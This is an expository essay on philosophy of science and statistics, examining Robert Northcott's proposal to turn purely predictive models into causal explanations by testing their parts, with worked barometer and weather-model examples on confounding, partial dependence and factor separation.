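# Turning a predictive model into a causal explanation by testing its parts with natural experiments

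## The proposal to explain by testing a predictive model part by part

Many sciences now forecast with models that work well but that nobody can fully interpret. A weather centre's model, a poll-based election forecast and a neural network can all be accurate while containing terms that correspond to no known cause. A *purely predictive model* is one that its makers built and selected for accurate prediction, and whose terms have no justified causal interpretation. Such a model is good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but much less useful for changing an outcome or understanding why it happened.

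Robert Northcott, a philosopher of science at Birkbeck College in London, proposed in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (2017) that a predictive model might come to explain as well, because where data are plentiful, natural experiments on particular parts of the model can justify some causal claims. A *part* is any piece that a modeller can change while holding the rest fixed, such as an input, a term in an equation, a sub-model, or a unit of a neural network. The proposal takes up about two paragraphs near the end of a paper that mainly defends prediction, so much of what follows is about what carrying it out would require.

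### Predicting, explaining and intervening

Northcott (2025), in *Chapter 1, Introduction*, of his book *Science for a Fragile World*, borrows the example of a cracked car radiator from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Suppose a breakdown service wants to predict each morning how many calls it will get about cracked radiators, and finds that the number of people scraping ice off their windscreens at dawn forecasts this well. Scraping ice doesn't crack radiators, but the count is a useful *proxy*, meaning that it predicts the outcome because it is associated with a cause, the frost.

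A *causal explanation* names a cause and says how the outcome would have differed had the cause differed. For example, the radiator cracked because the water in it froze and expanded, and it would have survived a mild night. An *intervention* changes one factor from outside the system and leaves the other causes as they were. An owner who drains the radiator intervenes on the water but not on the frost. In a *natural experiment*, one factor varies almost as if assigned at random, without the investigator arranging it. For example, a supermarket might mix up addresses and send free windscreen covers to half the households in a town, which then stop scraping ice off their windscreens. If their radiators still crack as often as everyone else's, scraping was not the cause.

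A claim's *warrant* is the evidence that justifies accepting it. The breakdown service has ample warrant for its forecasts but none for the claim that scraping cracks radiators, and another ten years of accurate forecasts would not provide any. *To Explain or to Predict?*, by the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010), gives a general account of why warrant for a model's predictions may not be warrant for a causal explanation. It starts from a theory on which one construct causes another through some function F. Constructs such as trust or poverty can't be measured directly, so the modeller fits a function f to measurable variables X and Y. Someone who models in order to explain wants f to match F as closely as possible, since otherwise testing f does not test the theory, while someone who models in order to predict cares about X and Y themselves and will accept any f that predicts Y well for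 new cases.

The two aims can favour different models even when the theory is true. Shmueli uses the standard breakdown of a forecast's expected squared error:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

The first term is scatter in the outcome, which remains even if the model is right. The second is squared bias, which comes from giving f the wrong form, and the third is estimation variance, which comes from estimating f on a limited sample. An explainer concentrates on reducing bias, while a forecaster tries to reduce the sum of all three terms. In a made-up example where the scatter is 4, the correct model has no bias but many quantities to estimate, so its estimation variance is 3 and its total is 7. A shorter model that leaves out a weak but real cause has a squared bias of 1 and an estimation variance of 1, for a total of 6. The forecaster should pick the shorter model even though it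 is wrong about the causes. Shmueli shows in an appendix that this can happen, so the model that predicts more accurately does not necessarily have the causes right.

She does give prediction a role in building theories. A model that predicts well from a large, rich dataset can uncover patterns nobody had thought to hypothesise, and so lead to new causal hypotheses. Those hypotheses then need testing, which Northcott addresses.

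### Why Northcott ties explanation to empirical success

Northcott's argument begins with a case in which prediction and explanation go together. A Newtonian model of a cannonball dropped from a tower treats the ball and the Earth as points and ignores the air, so it is literally false, but it predicts the time of the fall very accurately. He holds that this accuracy justifies accepting the model's account of how gravity moves the ball. It also justifies accepting that account for a heavier ball or a different tower, because we presume that the same cause is at work.

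Most of the social sciences are less fortunate, as are what Northcott calls field sciences, which study systems outside the laboratory that nobody engineered. Forecasts of unemployment a year ahead, or of the weather a month ahead, have been poor. A common response is to give up on prediction and aim for explanation. Researchers develop theories and mechanisms, and accept that these will predict most particular cases badly because many other factors are involved. Northcott thinks this strategy yields neither prediction nor explanation. His main evidence comes from US presidential elections.

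In the 2012 US presidential election, several poll aggregators, who combine many opinion polls into one forecast, correctly predicted the winner in all 51 contests (fifty states and the District of Columbia) and Barack Obama's national share to within a few tenths of a percentage point. On the morning of the vote, bookmakers' odds still gave Mitt Romney a chance of about 18%, and the InTrade futures market about 28%. Simple averaging would not have been enough to match the aggregators' accuracy. Northcott (2015), in *Opinion polling and election predictions*, describes the judgements they had to make, including how to respond to critics who charged that the polls contained too many Democrats and that pollsters should reweight their samples by party, as they do by age and sex. Reweighting makes sense if party affiliation is a stable trait, but it distorts the result if people who have settled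 on Obama then tend to call themselves Democrats. Across polls of the same state with similar headline figures, Romney's lead among independents was typically larger where more respondents called themselves Democrats, as one would expect if some Obama voters were switching between calling themselves Democrats and independents. The pollsters had been right not to reweight by party. This comes close to checking one part of a predictive model against variation that nobody arranged, although Northcott presents it as an example of forecasting.

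Poll aggregation explains Obama's victory only by showing that most voters intended to vote for him. Northcott finds that the models political scientists build on "fundamentals", such as economic growth, incumbency and the perceived extremism of the candidates, do not provide a deeper explanation. On one estimate, the best of them miss the incumbent party's vote share by 2 to 3 points on average, and therefore the gap between the candidates by about 5 points. Vote shares are rarely far from 50%, and the models often get the winner wrong. The model with by far the highest weight among them owes some of its success to presidential approval, which is itself a polling result.

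Northcott doubts that the election models have identified even some of the causes. One model uses growth in GDP, and another uses growth in disposable income together with military deaths abroad. Since they reach roughly the same modest accuracy with different variables, there is little reason to believe that any one model has found the real causes. In a laboratory science, one would test each suspected cause in isolation, but nobody can do that with a national election.

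Northcott's other example of success is weather forecasting. By 2012, seven-day forecasts were as reliable as three-day forecasts had been twenty years earlier, though the basic equations of fluid motion had not changed. Northcott credits better data, faster computers, the practice of running about fifty slightly different simulations at once, and many additions to the model that theory suggested but did not dictate. Forecasters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tried many forms of each addition and kept whichever predicted best. For mountains, they kept the less physically realistic version. They left the coupling of ocean and atmosphere out of one set of simulations because it made the results slightly worse, despite good theoretical reasons for including it. After many such choices, nobody can justify a causal interpretation of every term in the model.

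Northcott sorts his cases into a table of four slots.

| | Explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful prediction** | Newtonian cannonball | Polling aggregation, weather forecasting |
| **Unsuccessful prediction** | (empty) | Fundamentals models of elections; perhaps much of social science |

The argument depends on the slot for explanation without predictive success being empty. To explain causally is to identify a cause that was really there, and a claim to have done so needs warrant. Northcott says that in science this warrant has to be empirical success. A theorist who accepts bad predictions in the hope of explaining anyway therefore ends up with neither prediction nor explanation (bottom right), when prediction without explanation (top right) may have been within reach.

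This would be absurd without two qualifications. First, the success may come after the event. A tennis player who failed to foresee a win can still explain it by the opponent's injury halfway through, provided the injury really did decide the match. Second, the success may come from somewhere else. For example, controlled laboratory experiments can provide evidence for a cause even when other influences swamp its effect in the field. With these qualifications, the claim is that explanation requires some kind of empirical success somewhere, which is much weaker than the table makes it look at first, and harder to deny.

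Adrian Currie, a philosopher at Exeter, disputes a later version of it. In his review of Northcott's book *Science for a Fragile World*, Currie (2026) grants that no general theory will predict which animals turn up in a particular tidepool. But larger pools might on the whole hold more species, and a general theory might explain that trend without having predicted it. He expects Northcott to reply that general theories can succeed on dependable trends like this one. That reply would keep the slot empty, but only by counting the fit between theory and trend as an empirical success. The outcome matters little for a model that already predicts well, since it belongs in the top row whatever one decides about the bottom row.

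### What an overall score leaves open

To move from the top right of the table to the top left, a modeller has to support claims about the model's individual parts. The usual method of testing in weather forecasting makes this difficult. Forecasters change something in the model and check whether its predictions as a whole improve. Northcott calls this testing holistic, after *holism*, the view that evidence bears on a model as a whole, so nobody can attribute success or failure to a single part.

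If forecasters change one part of a model and its score improves, they can't assume the same change would help in every version of the model, because its effect may depend on the parts they left alone. Suppose a model has an average error of 10. A new cloud formula alone reduces the error to 8, and a new soil formula alone reduces it to 9. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both would have an error of 7, but suppose its error is 9.5. The difference of 2.5 is the *interaction* between the changes. The new cloud formula improves the forecast when paired with the old soil formula, reducing the error by 2, but worsens it when paired with the new one, increasing the error by 0.5.

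Northcott reports that unstable effects like these are common in practice, and he quotes ECMWF researchers on how hard it is to understand what a change in formulation does to their model's behaviour. A causal explanation needs a claim about how the outcome would have differed if a particular factor had been different. An overall score doesn't provide this for any single factor. Two faults may offset each other, leaving the score the same as if both parts were sound.

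The restriction applies to parts. A whole package can have a well-established effect even when nobody knows what its components contribute. Northcott mentions chemotherapies that work by unknown mechanisms, and government auctions of radio spectrum, whose designers tested their rules together. He counts the resulting ability to intervene as causal knowledge "of a kind". This knowledge is hard to apply to new cases. Much of the laborious testing has to be repeated for each new auction because the designers cannot say which rules produced the effect.

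### The proposal and its hedges

Northcott thinks weather forecasting offers some partial exceptions. In one, the ECMWF changed how its model treated tropical convection and the way ice clouds absorb and reflect radiation, then checked whether the two changes interacted. The interaction was relatively small, so he concludes that the modellers could justifiably attribute particular improvements in the forecasts to particular changes.

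In the paper's last section, he generalises from this and writes that a purely predictive model may sometimes generate explanations too. With a lot of data, "it is more possible to run natural experiments in order to test non-holistically" what particular parts of the model do. Modellers may then be justified in making "certain causal—and thus explanatory—claims", which would start to move the model into the same category as the cannonball.

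Almost every phrase there is qualified. "More possible" compares plentiful data with scarce data and does not guarantee a result. "Certain" claims means only some of them, so the untested parts of the model remain as uninterpreted as before. Northcott presents the weather cases as examples of such a move, then adds that they are at least tentative steps towards one. He is firm, however, that forecasters had to put prediction first, departing from established theory where that helped, and that only their predictive success made any later explanation possible. He thinks that if they had held out for a model in which every term had a clear physical meaning, they would have ended up in the same position as the fundamentals modellers.

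His two examples illustrate the condition about data. Fewer than 20 US presidential elections have good enough records for the fundamentals models, and thousands of economic variables might plausibly matter. With so few cases, many combinations of variables will fit about equally well, and a new case arrives only every four years. The ECMWF uses over 10 million observations a day, and it can test any change to its model on a vast archive of past weather and again on tomorrow's weather. Those observations amount to far fewer than 10 million independent tests, because neighbouring stations report on the same storm. Still, the archive is large enough for a forecaster to run the model with each of two changes, with both and with neither, and to find differences in score that stand out from chance, whereas 20 elections are too few for this.

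### Changing the model and watching the world

The weather example is not a natural experiment in the usual sense, although Northcott calls it one. The ECMWF researchers chose which formulas to change, reran the model, and scored the results against weather that had already happened. The test did not change anything in the atmosphere. The usual name for such a rerun is a *sensitivity experiment*. Elsewhere in the same paper, Northcott compares one candidate's vote shares in two states, and there he uses "natural experiment" in its ordinary sense, for a difference that researchers did not create.

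"A natural experiment on a part" can therefore mean either of two procedures:

- (a) change the part, rerun the model and score it again on the same observations;
- (b) find an event in the world that varied the thing the part represents, and see what followed.

The two procedures can give very different answers, as the breakdown service shows. Procedure (a) deletes the scraping count from the model and forecasts last winter again. The forecasts get much worse, which establishes a *claim about the model*, that changing this part changes the model's output or accuracy. Procedure (b) uses the winter in which half the town received windscreen covers by mistake. Those households scraped less, but their radiators cracked as often as ever. This tests a *claim about the world*, that the factor the part stands for has the stated effect outside the model, and here the claim turns out to be false.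 Both results are correct, because the scraping count is among the most valuable parts of the model even though scraping does nothing to radiators.

Moving from the first kind of claim to the second requires a further premise, that the part improves the score because it represents its process correctly. A small interaction between two changes shows that the effect of one is much the same with or without the other, which rules out one way of misattributing an improvement. It does not establish the premise, because the new ice-cloud formula might still be making up for a fault in some third, unchanged part. Northcott concludes that particular improvements in the weather model's predictions are attributable to particular changes in the model. The evidence supports this conclusion, which is a claim about the model. The causal and explanatory claims in his final section require claims about the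 world, for which the weather example is incomplete evidence.

A longer archive also makes the score in (a) more precise, but it helps (b) only if it includes an occasion when the factor of interest changed while the factors that usually change with it did not. If everyone in town scraped on every frosty morning and on no other, a thousand years of records could not separate the effect of scraping from that of frost. One winter of misdelivered covers could separate them, because scraping would vary while the frost stayed the same.

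### Northcott's later work

Northcott has neither withdrawn nor developed the proposal in print since. His Birkbeck staff page, *Prof Robert Northcott*, lists his publications up to 2026, and none of the titles is about testing predictive models part by part. Several later works, however, are relevant to the conditions he attached to the proposal.

Judging by its subject, the most relevant paper is Northcott's *Big data and prediction* (2019), which asks whether data-intensive methods have transformed forecasting. He examines elections, the weather, GDP and the results of policies suggested by economic experiments. He concludes that in these four cases the methods improve prediction "either limitedly or not at all", with limited prospects of doing better. This is compatible with his 2017 view, which gave large quantities of data much of the credit for progress in weather forecasting, if his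 2019 target is the hope that data and algorithms can do without theory, rather than the use of data to refine a physical model. His conclusion about weather is now dated, since forecasting centres, including the ECMWF, run systems that learned from archived data. The 2019 paper is about how well models predict, so it doesn't affect the logic of the 2017 proposal. But if few models in a field predict well, the proposal will seldom apply there, because there will be few models to test part by part.

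Northcott's 2025 book sets a tighter limit on what a test could justify. Its central distinction is between stable relations and *fragile* ones, which hold only unpredictably from case to case. Northcott argues that laboratory experiments and many statistical methods depend on stability, because a result obtained in one place will not otherwise carry over to another. Where relations are fragile, an explanation is usually warranted for only one case or a few. His handbook chapter *Prediction, history and political science* takes the same view and argues against much of political scientists' large-sample statistical testing of past events. For the 2017 proposal, this means that passing a test supports a part of the model only in the setting where it was tested. The effects of model changes look fragile in this sense, since forecasters cannot tell beforehand what an alteration will do once the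 rest of the model has changed. Northcott does not draw this connection in the book's introduction, but it follows naturally from his definition.

In *Science for a Fragile World*, Robert Northcott recommends what he calls case work, the close investigation of one situation at a time, in place of general theory. Christopher Clarke, a philosopher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, warmly recommends the book in *Robert Northcott's Science for a Fragile World* (2026). His one substantial reservation is that Northcott gives examples of good case work without explaining how the evidence in them warrants the causal conclusions. The 2017 paper has the same gap. Northcott holds there that testing a part separately can warrant certain causal claims, but he gives no rule for working out which ones.

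## Deciding which causal claim the test is about

Before testing part of a predictive model, a modeller has to decide which causal claim the test should support. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, much as the scraping count predicted cracked radiators. A few invented figures are enough to work out what evidence each claim needs.

### Three claims about a barometer

Suppose that atmospheric pressure is low on 30% of days. Storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of other days, and the pressure causes the difference. A barometer reads the pressure correctly 95% of the time, whatever the pressure is. Over 2,000 days, the record would look like this.

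| Pressure | Barometer reads | Days | Days followed by a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "low" | 570 | 456 |
| Low | "high" | 30 | 24 |
| Not low | "low" | 70 | 7 |
| Not low | "high" | 1,330 | 133 |

Storms follow 463 of the 640 "low" readings, or 72%, and 157 of the 1,360 "high" readings, or about 12%. A forecaster with only the barometer who predicts a storm whenever it reads "low" is right on 83% of days and catches 463 of the 620 storms. Without the barometer, she can only give the same 31% chance every day. Her best yes-or-no forecast is then always "no", which is right on 69% of days but misses every storm. The claim about the model, that deleting the barometer makes the forecasts much worse, is therefore true.

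Suppose that someone glues the needle to "low". The pressure still falls on 30% of days, so storms follow on 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of days. Gluing the needle to "high" also gives 31%, so the claim about the world, that the reading affects the storms, is false. Testing it requires days when the reading changed for some reason unconnected with the weather. The record contains 100 of them, the days when the instrument misread. On the 30 low-pressure days when it read "high", storms followed 24 times, which is the same 80% as on other low-pressure days. But identifying those days requires a separate measurement of pressure.

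We might also want to explain a particular outcome. Suppose pressure fell last Tuesday and a storm followed. Knowing how pressure affects storms in general isn't enough to tell us whether the low pressure caused that storm, because storms also follow 10% of days without low pressure, and one might have followed Tuesday anyway. To answer that, we need good evidence for the general effect, the fact that pressure was low that day, and some basis for judging what would have happened otherwise.

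*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) draws a related distinction among three things people mean when they call a variable important: it has a large impact on the model's output, it contributes to the model's accuracy, or changing it would change the outcome. The first two are claims about the model, and one can be true without the other. For example, a model that has fitted noise in its data may respond strongly to an input that adds nothing to its accuracy on new cases.

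The figures of 72% and 12% still describe the weather as well as the model, because storms do follow "low" readings more often. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the phenomenon it represents. They show how suitably designed methods can recover features of the data's probability distribution from an opaque model. But without further assumptions, those features are only associations.

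### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

Most models have many inputs, and nobody can see from a neural network's equations what one of them does. A common tool for finding out is the *partial dependence plot*, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. The modeller takes every case in the dataset, sets the input of interest to the same value x, leaves the other inputs as they were, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other values of x traces a curve. In symbols:

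PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, cᵢ)

Here g is the model, n is the number of cases and cᵢ is the other inputs of case i. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the plot as showing a model's average prediction if a feature had a given value for everyone. In its example, a patient's predicted risk climbs steeply once ST depression, a measurement from an electrocardiogram, passes 2 mm. The modeller changes only the model's input, although the description sounds like an intervention, and the same guide warns that the plot shows association rather than cause and effect.

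Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's formula nevertheless matches one that Judea Pearl had published in 1993 for calculating the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. Pearl's formula is called the *back-door adjustment*:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

The left side is the average outcome Y if someone sets X to x. The right side takes the average outcome among cases with X = x and C = c, then weights it by how common c is in the whole population. A good predictive model's output g(x, c) approximates that average outcome, and averaging g(x, c) over the whole dataset weights each c by how common it is. This is the same calculation as the right side if C contains all the model's other inputs.

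The weights distinguish an effect from an association. Of the 640 days when the barometer reads "low", 89% have low pressure, so an ordinary average over those days gives 0.89 × 80% + 0.11 × 10% = 72%. The back-door formula instead uses the share of low-pressure days in the whole record, which is 30%, and gives 31% whether the barometer reads "low" or "high".

Now suppose a forecaster builds a model with both the reading and the true pressure as inputs, and it correctly learns that the reading adds nothing once the pressure is known. The partial dependence plot for the reading is flat at 31%, which is exactly what gluing the needle would show. If she leaves out the pressure, the plot runs from 12% to 72%. She followed the same procedure both times, and neither plot shows whether it can be interpreted causally.

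### What the causal reading requires

For a causal interpretation, Zhao and Hastie require a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to justify a causal diagram, and a suitable plot. The plot is the easiest of these to produce, but an average curve can hide opposite effects in different cases, so they also draw a separate curve for each case.

Partial dependence uses the model's predictions for combinations of inputs that may be rare, so a good model has to be accurate for those too. In the barometer example, it uses predictions for days when the reading is "low" but the pressure isn't, and the record has only 70 such days. If the barometer never erred, there would be none, and the model's predictions for such days would be guesswork, however well it predicted real days.

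A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as pressure influences both the reading and the storms. It creates a *back-door path*, a chain of arrows between the two that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. Under Pearl's *back-door criterion*, the formula is valid if the adjustment variables block every back-door path and include no effects of the supposed cause.

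Adjusting for a poor measurement of a confounder removes only part of the confounding. Suppose the forecaster can't measure pressure directly and instead adds a second barometer, also 95% accurate, with errors independent of the first one's. The partial dependence for the first barometer now runs from 17% to 47%. This gap of 30 percentage points is about half the original spurious effect, but it is still spurious, because gluing either needle in place would not change the weather.

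Adding more variables isn't always safe either, because some of them may be *colliders*, variables that two others both influence. Adjusting for a collider can create an association between those two where none existed. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified equation, glucose is 85 plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected glucose level is therefore 129 both for a healthy patient who ate 110 units and for a diabetic patient who ate 10. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, although breakfast doesn't affect whether they have it.

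Martin and Haufe show that Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for a prediction among a model's inputs, make a large breakfast look protective. Their alternative treats the other inputs as if someone had set their values rather than observed them, and it gives carbohydrate no importance. But calculating it requires knowing which variables cause which, and observations alone generally don't establish that.

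Zhao and Hastie applied the causal reading to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They trained three kinds of model and plotted predicted prices against the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air. Predicted prices hardly changed until pollution reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then fell. To read this as an effect of pollution, they assumed that pollution did not cause any of the other inputs and that those inputs blocked every back-door path. They describe such assumptions as their subjective judgement, and say that the drop might come from remaining confounding. The first assumption may also be wrong, because dirty air could drive better-off households away and so raise the percentage of poorer residents, which is one of the other inputs. Holding that percentage fixed would then remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

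Zhao and Hastie found that houses further from the city's employment centres cost more overall, but that among otherwise similar areas, the predicted price is higher very close to the centres. They suggest that distance has an indirect effect, for example through lower crime, that opposes its direct effect. The claim "distance raises prices" could therefore be true of the *total effect*, which includes everything that distance changes in turn, but false of the *direct effect*, which is the effect when those other things are held fixed.

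### When a predictive model does yield causal effects

Techniques exist for extracting a small causal graph from a large neural network and checking it by changing parts of the network. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, argues that a graph extracted from an ordinary predictive model is only a starting point, because it describes how the model's output depends on its inputs. A perfect extraction from the barometer model would have a single arrow from the reading to the storm. That graph would be accurate about the model, and a reasonable hypothesis about the weather for someone who had never seen a barometer, but gluing the needle in place would refute the hypothesis.

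Buijsman's main example is a model that predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for those with asthma, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A graph extracted from the model would therefore show asthma lowering the risk of death. The level of care is better seen as a step between asthma and survival than as a confounder, as Buijsman describes it, because intensive care does not give anyone asthma. Under the hospitals' policy, having asthma may really have lowered a patient's risk, but it would be a mistake to conclude that asthmatic patients need less care. The example still supports Buijsman's caution, because the extracted graph doesn't specify which of these claims it is about.

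He expects that adding the missing variables would help but not solve the problem, because a predictive model doesn't represent how its inputs cause one another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, are more optimistic. They prove that a model can yield causal effects even if no one knows how its inputs are related, provided the data include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. They also assume accurate statistical tests and a model that gets the probabilities right. Their procedure searches the data for the direct causes, then trains a model, however opaque, on those alone. Changing one input while holding the others fixed gives that input's direct effect, and every variable that isn't a direct cause has a direct effect of zero.

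This works for the barometer when the data include true pressure. The procedure finds that readings are unrelated to storms among days with the same pressure, discards the barometer, and correctly gives it no effect. If pressure is missing, the condition fails. The reading is then the only variable associated with storms, so the procedure wrongly selects it as a direct cause and gives it an effect of 61 percentage points, without any warning. Li and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they could make sure that all the direct causes were present, but a forecaster with real data would need some other way to know this.

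The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Li and colleagues estimate only direct effects. Suppose low pressure damages roofs only by raising the wind. If the data include wind speed, their procedure assigns pressure no effect on the damage, which is correct for the direct effect. But an insurer who wants to know whether the damage would have happened at normal pressure needs the total effect, and estimating that requires knowing that pressure drives the wind. Buijsman's complaint about the missing relations between inputs therefore applies fully to total effects.

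An ordinary model can also get an effect right when the input is unrelated to the other inputs and to any hidden confounder. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft, demonstrates this in a simulation where 10,000 customers decide whether to renew a subscription and every true effect is known. The state of the economy met this condition, and the model estimated its effect roughly correctly. Discounts slightly encouraged renewal, but the model showed them discouraging it, because sales staff gave the largest ones to customers with the least need for the product. The model also showed an effect of advertising where there was none, even though the confounders, product usage and time since the last upgrade, were among its inputs. Such models are fitted to be simple, and this one used advertising spending as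 a summary of both confounders.

The same thing could happen to a model given both the barometer reading and the true pressure. The two agree on 95% of days, so a training method that favours fewer inputs might keep the reading and drop the pressure. Dillon and colleagues corrected their estimate for advertising with *double machine learning*, which Buijsman also recommends. One model predicts the supposed cause from the confounders, another predicts the outcome from them, and the analyst checks whether the two models' errors are related. In the barometer example, subtracting the reading predicted from the pressure leaves the instrument's error, which is unrelated to storms. The method still requires someone to have identified pressure as the confounder and measured it.

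Improving the predictions can't replace knowing the causal structure. Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, simulated 28,800 datasets and fitted about 1.7 million models to them, comparing only models with the same causal structure. When that structure was unbiased, better prediction generally went with better estimates of the effect. For outcomes with only a lower limit, this held in 95% to 99% of datasets, compared with 59% to 79% when the structure was biased. The difference was smaller for outcomes that also had an upper limit. The barometer model's structure is biased because it leaves out the confounder. Replacing the barometer with one that is 99% accurate improves the forecasts, but it also widens the gap between "low" and "high" readings from 61 to 68 points. The true effect is zero, so the causal estimate gets worse.

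### From a general effect to one storm

A forecaster with good evidence that low pressure causes storms still has to show that it caused Tuesday's storm. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate this difference with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court asked whether the drug could cause diabetes, and separately whether it had done so in two test cases. It accepted that general causation was worth considering at the highest dose, but found that neither woman had shown that the drug caused her diabetes.

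Nobody can observe the same day with and without low pressure, but data on many days can still limit the possible answers. Take 100 low-pressure days, of which 80 have storms. If nothing confounds pressure and storms, about 10 of those 100 days would have had storms at normal pressure. At most 10 of the 80 storms would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 70 of them, or 87.5%, happened only because pressure was low. All 80 might have, if the 10 days that would have been stormy at normal pressure were among the 20 that stayed calm. If Tuesday was a typical low-pressure day, the probability that low pressure caused its storm is therefore between 87.5% and 100%.

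*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives the general lower limit as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, here 80/10 = 8. A risk ratio below 2 puts this limit under 50%, but the factor may still be more likely than not to have been the cause, because the true probability may be well above the limit. If we also assume that low pressure never prevents a storm that would otherwise have happened, the probability is exactly 87.5%. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) credits this result to Pearl and Tian.

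The formula gives a meaningful answer only if the risk ratio measures a real effect. Someone who applied it to the barometer's figures of 72% and 12% would wrongly conclude that the "low" reading had at least an 84% chance of having caused Tuesday's storm.

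## Replacing one part at a time and measuring how the parts interact

The easiest parts of a model to test are those that modellers have recently replaced, because the old versions still exist. A weather centre that has adopted a new cloud formula can put the old one back, leave everything else alone and rerun last winter's forecasts. Any change in the score then comes from the cloud formula. But one rerun isn't enough to work out how much each of several parts contributed to an improvement, because parts can interact.

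### Four versions of one model

Suppose a centre has replaced both its cloud formula and its soil formula. It can run the model with both new formulas, with only the old cloud formula restored, with only the old soil formula restored, and with both restored. All four versions forecast the same days, because one version could otherwise do better only because its days had easier weather. They also start from the same conditions, and the centre scores them against the same observations. Here are made-up average errors for two models.

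| Cloud formula | Soil formula | Error, nearly additive model | Error, clashing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10 | 10 |
| New | Old | 8 | 8 |
| Old | New | 9 | 9 |
| New | New | 6.8 | 9 |

The interaction is the gain from making both changes, minus the gains from making each one alone. For the nearly additive model it is

(10 − 6.8) − (10 − 8) − (10 − 9) = 3.2 − 2 − 1 = 0.2

The new cloud formula reduces the error by 2 points with the old soil formula and by 2.2 with the new one. The new soil formula reduces it by 1 point with the old cloud formula and by 1.2 with the new one. Because each formula's effect depends little on the other, the centre can attribute about 2 points of the improvement to the cloud formula and about 1 to the soil formula.

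For the clashing model, the interaction is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. The new cloud formula reduces the error by 2 with the old soil formula but has no effect with the new one. The new soil formula reduces the error by 1 with the old cloud formula and increases it by 1 with the new one. The centre can still make conditional claims, for example that the new cloud formula helps when the soil formula is old, but it can't say how much of the overall improvement came from the new cloud formula.

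Many modellers run fewer than four versions. *Factor Separation in the Atmosphere* (2011) describes the common practice of comparing a control run with a run that has one factor switched off. In the clashing model, a modeller who added the new parts one at a time to the old version would find both useful. If the modeller instead removed them one at a time from the new version, the cloud formula would seem useless and the soil formula harmful. Both sets of measurements would be correct, but neither would include all four errors needed to calculate the interaction.

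A small interaction can also change sign depending on how the centre measures error. If the errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, the centre could equally well report their squares. For the nearly additive model these are 100, 64, 81 and 46.24, and the interaction changes from +0.2 to −1.24, which is still small beside the separate gains of 36 and 19. The conflict in the clashing model remains, because squaring doesn't change which of two errors is larger. The new soil formula still reduces the error in one version and increases it in the other.

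### More than two parts

In 1993, Stein and Alpert extended this calculation to any number of parts, and atmospheric scientists call the method *factor separation*. Let G be the reduction in error compared with the version in which every part is old. With three new parts a, b and c, the method gives each part a "pure" contribution, such as G(a), and each pair an interaction, such as G(ab) − G(a) − G(b). The three parts together have a further interaction,

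G(abc) − G(ab) − G(ac) − G(bc) + G(a) + G(b) + G(c)

which is what remains of the joint gain after subtracting the separate gains and the interactions between pairs. Calculating every term requires a run for every combination of old and new parts. That means 2ⁿ runs for n parts, or 8 for three parts, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten.

A modeller can save computer time by running only some of the combinations, but then an interaction may look like the effect of a single part. Suppose a centre replaces the cloud, soil and snow formulas in a model whose error is 10. The new cloud formula has no effect, while the new soil and snow formulas each reduce the error by 1 when used alone and by 4 when used together. The centre runs only four of the eight possible versions. The three with a single new formula have errors of 10 (cloud), 9 (soil) and 9 (snow), and the one with all three new formulas has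 an error of 6. The two versions with the new cloud formula average 8 and the two without it average 9, so the centre would credit the cloud formula with an improvement that comes entirely from the interaction between soil and snow.

Niyogi, Raman and Alapaty (1999) developed a series of tests for a land-surface model. The tests ranged from changing one setting at a time, to partial designs like this one, to explicit estimates of how pairs of settings interact. They wanted to find out whether errors in the individual settings accumulate or tend to offset each other, which one-at-a-time tests can't show.

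Large interactions also make each part's measured contribution depend on the order in which the parts are replaced. If the centre with the clashing model installs the cloud formula before the soil formula, the cloud formula adds 2 and the soil formula then subtracts 1. In the opposite order, the soil formula adds 1 and the cloud formula adds nothing. Both orders give the true total of 1. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, discuss the same problem for the Pliocene, a warm period about 3 million years ago, where they ask how much of the warmth came from extra carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets. A modeller who changes the carbon dioxide first will generally get a different answer from one who changes the ice first.

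They average each part's contribution over all the possible orders, of which there are n! for n parts. In the clashing model, this gives 1 to clouds and 0 to soil, as does splitting the interaction equally between the two. The same formula defines Shapley values, which are used to divide credit for a prediction and which made a large breakfast look protective against diabetes. The averaged contributions add up to the whole change and don't depend on where the modeller starts. But a contribution of 0 for soil is a poor guide to what will happen if someone changes the soil formula, because the error will go either up or down by 1.

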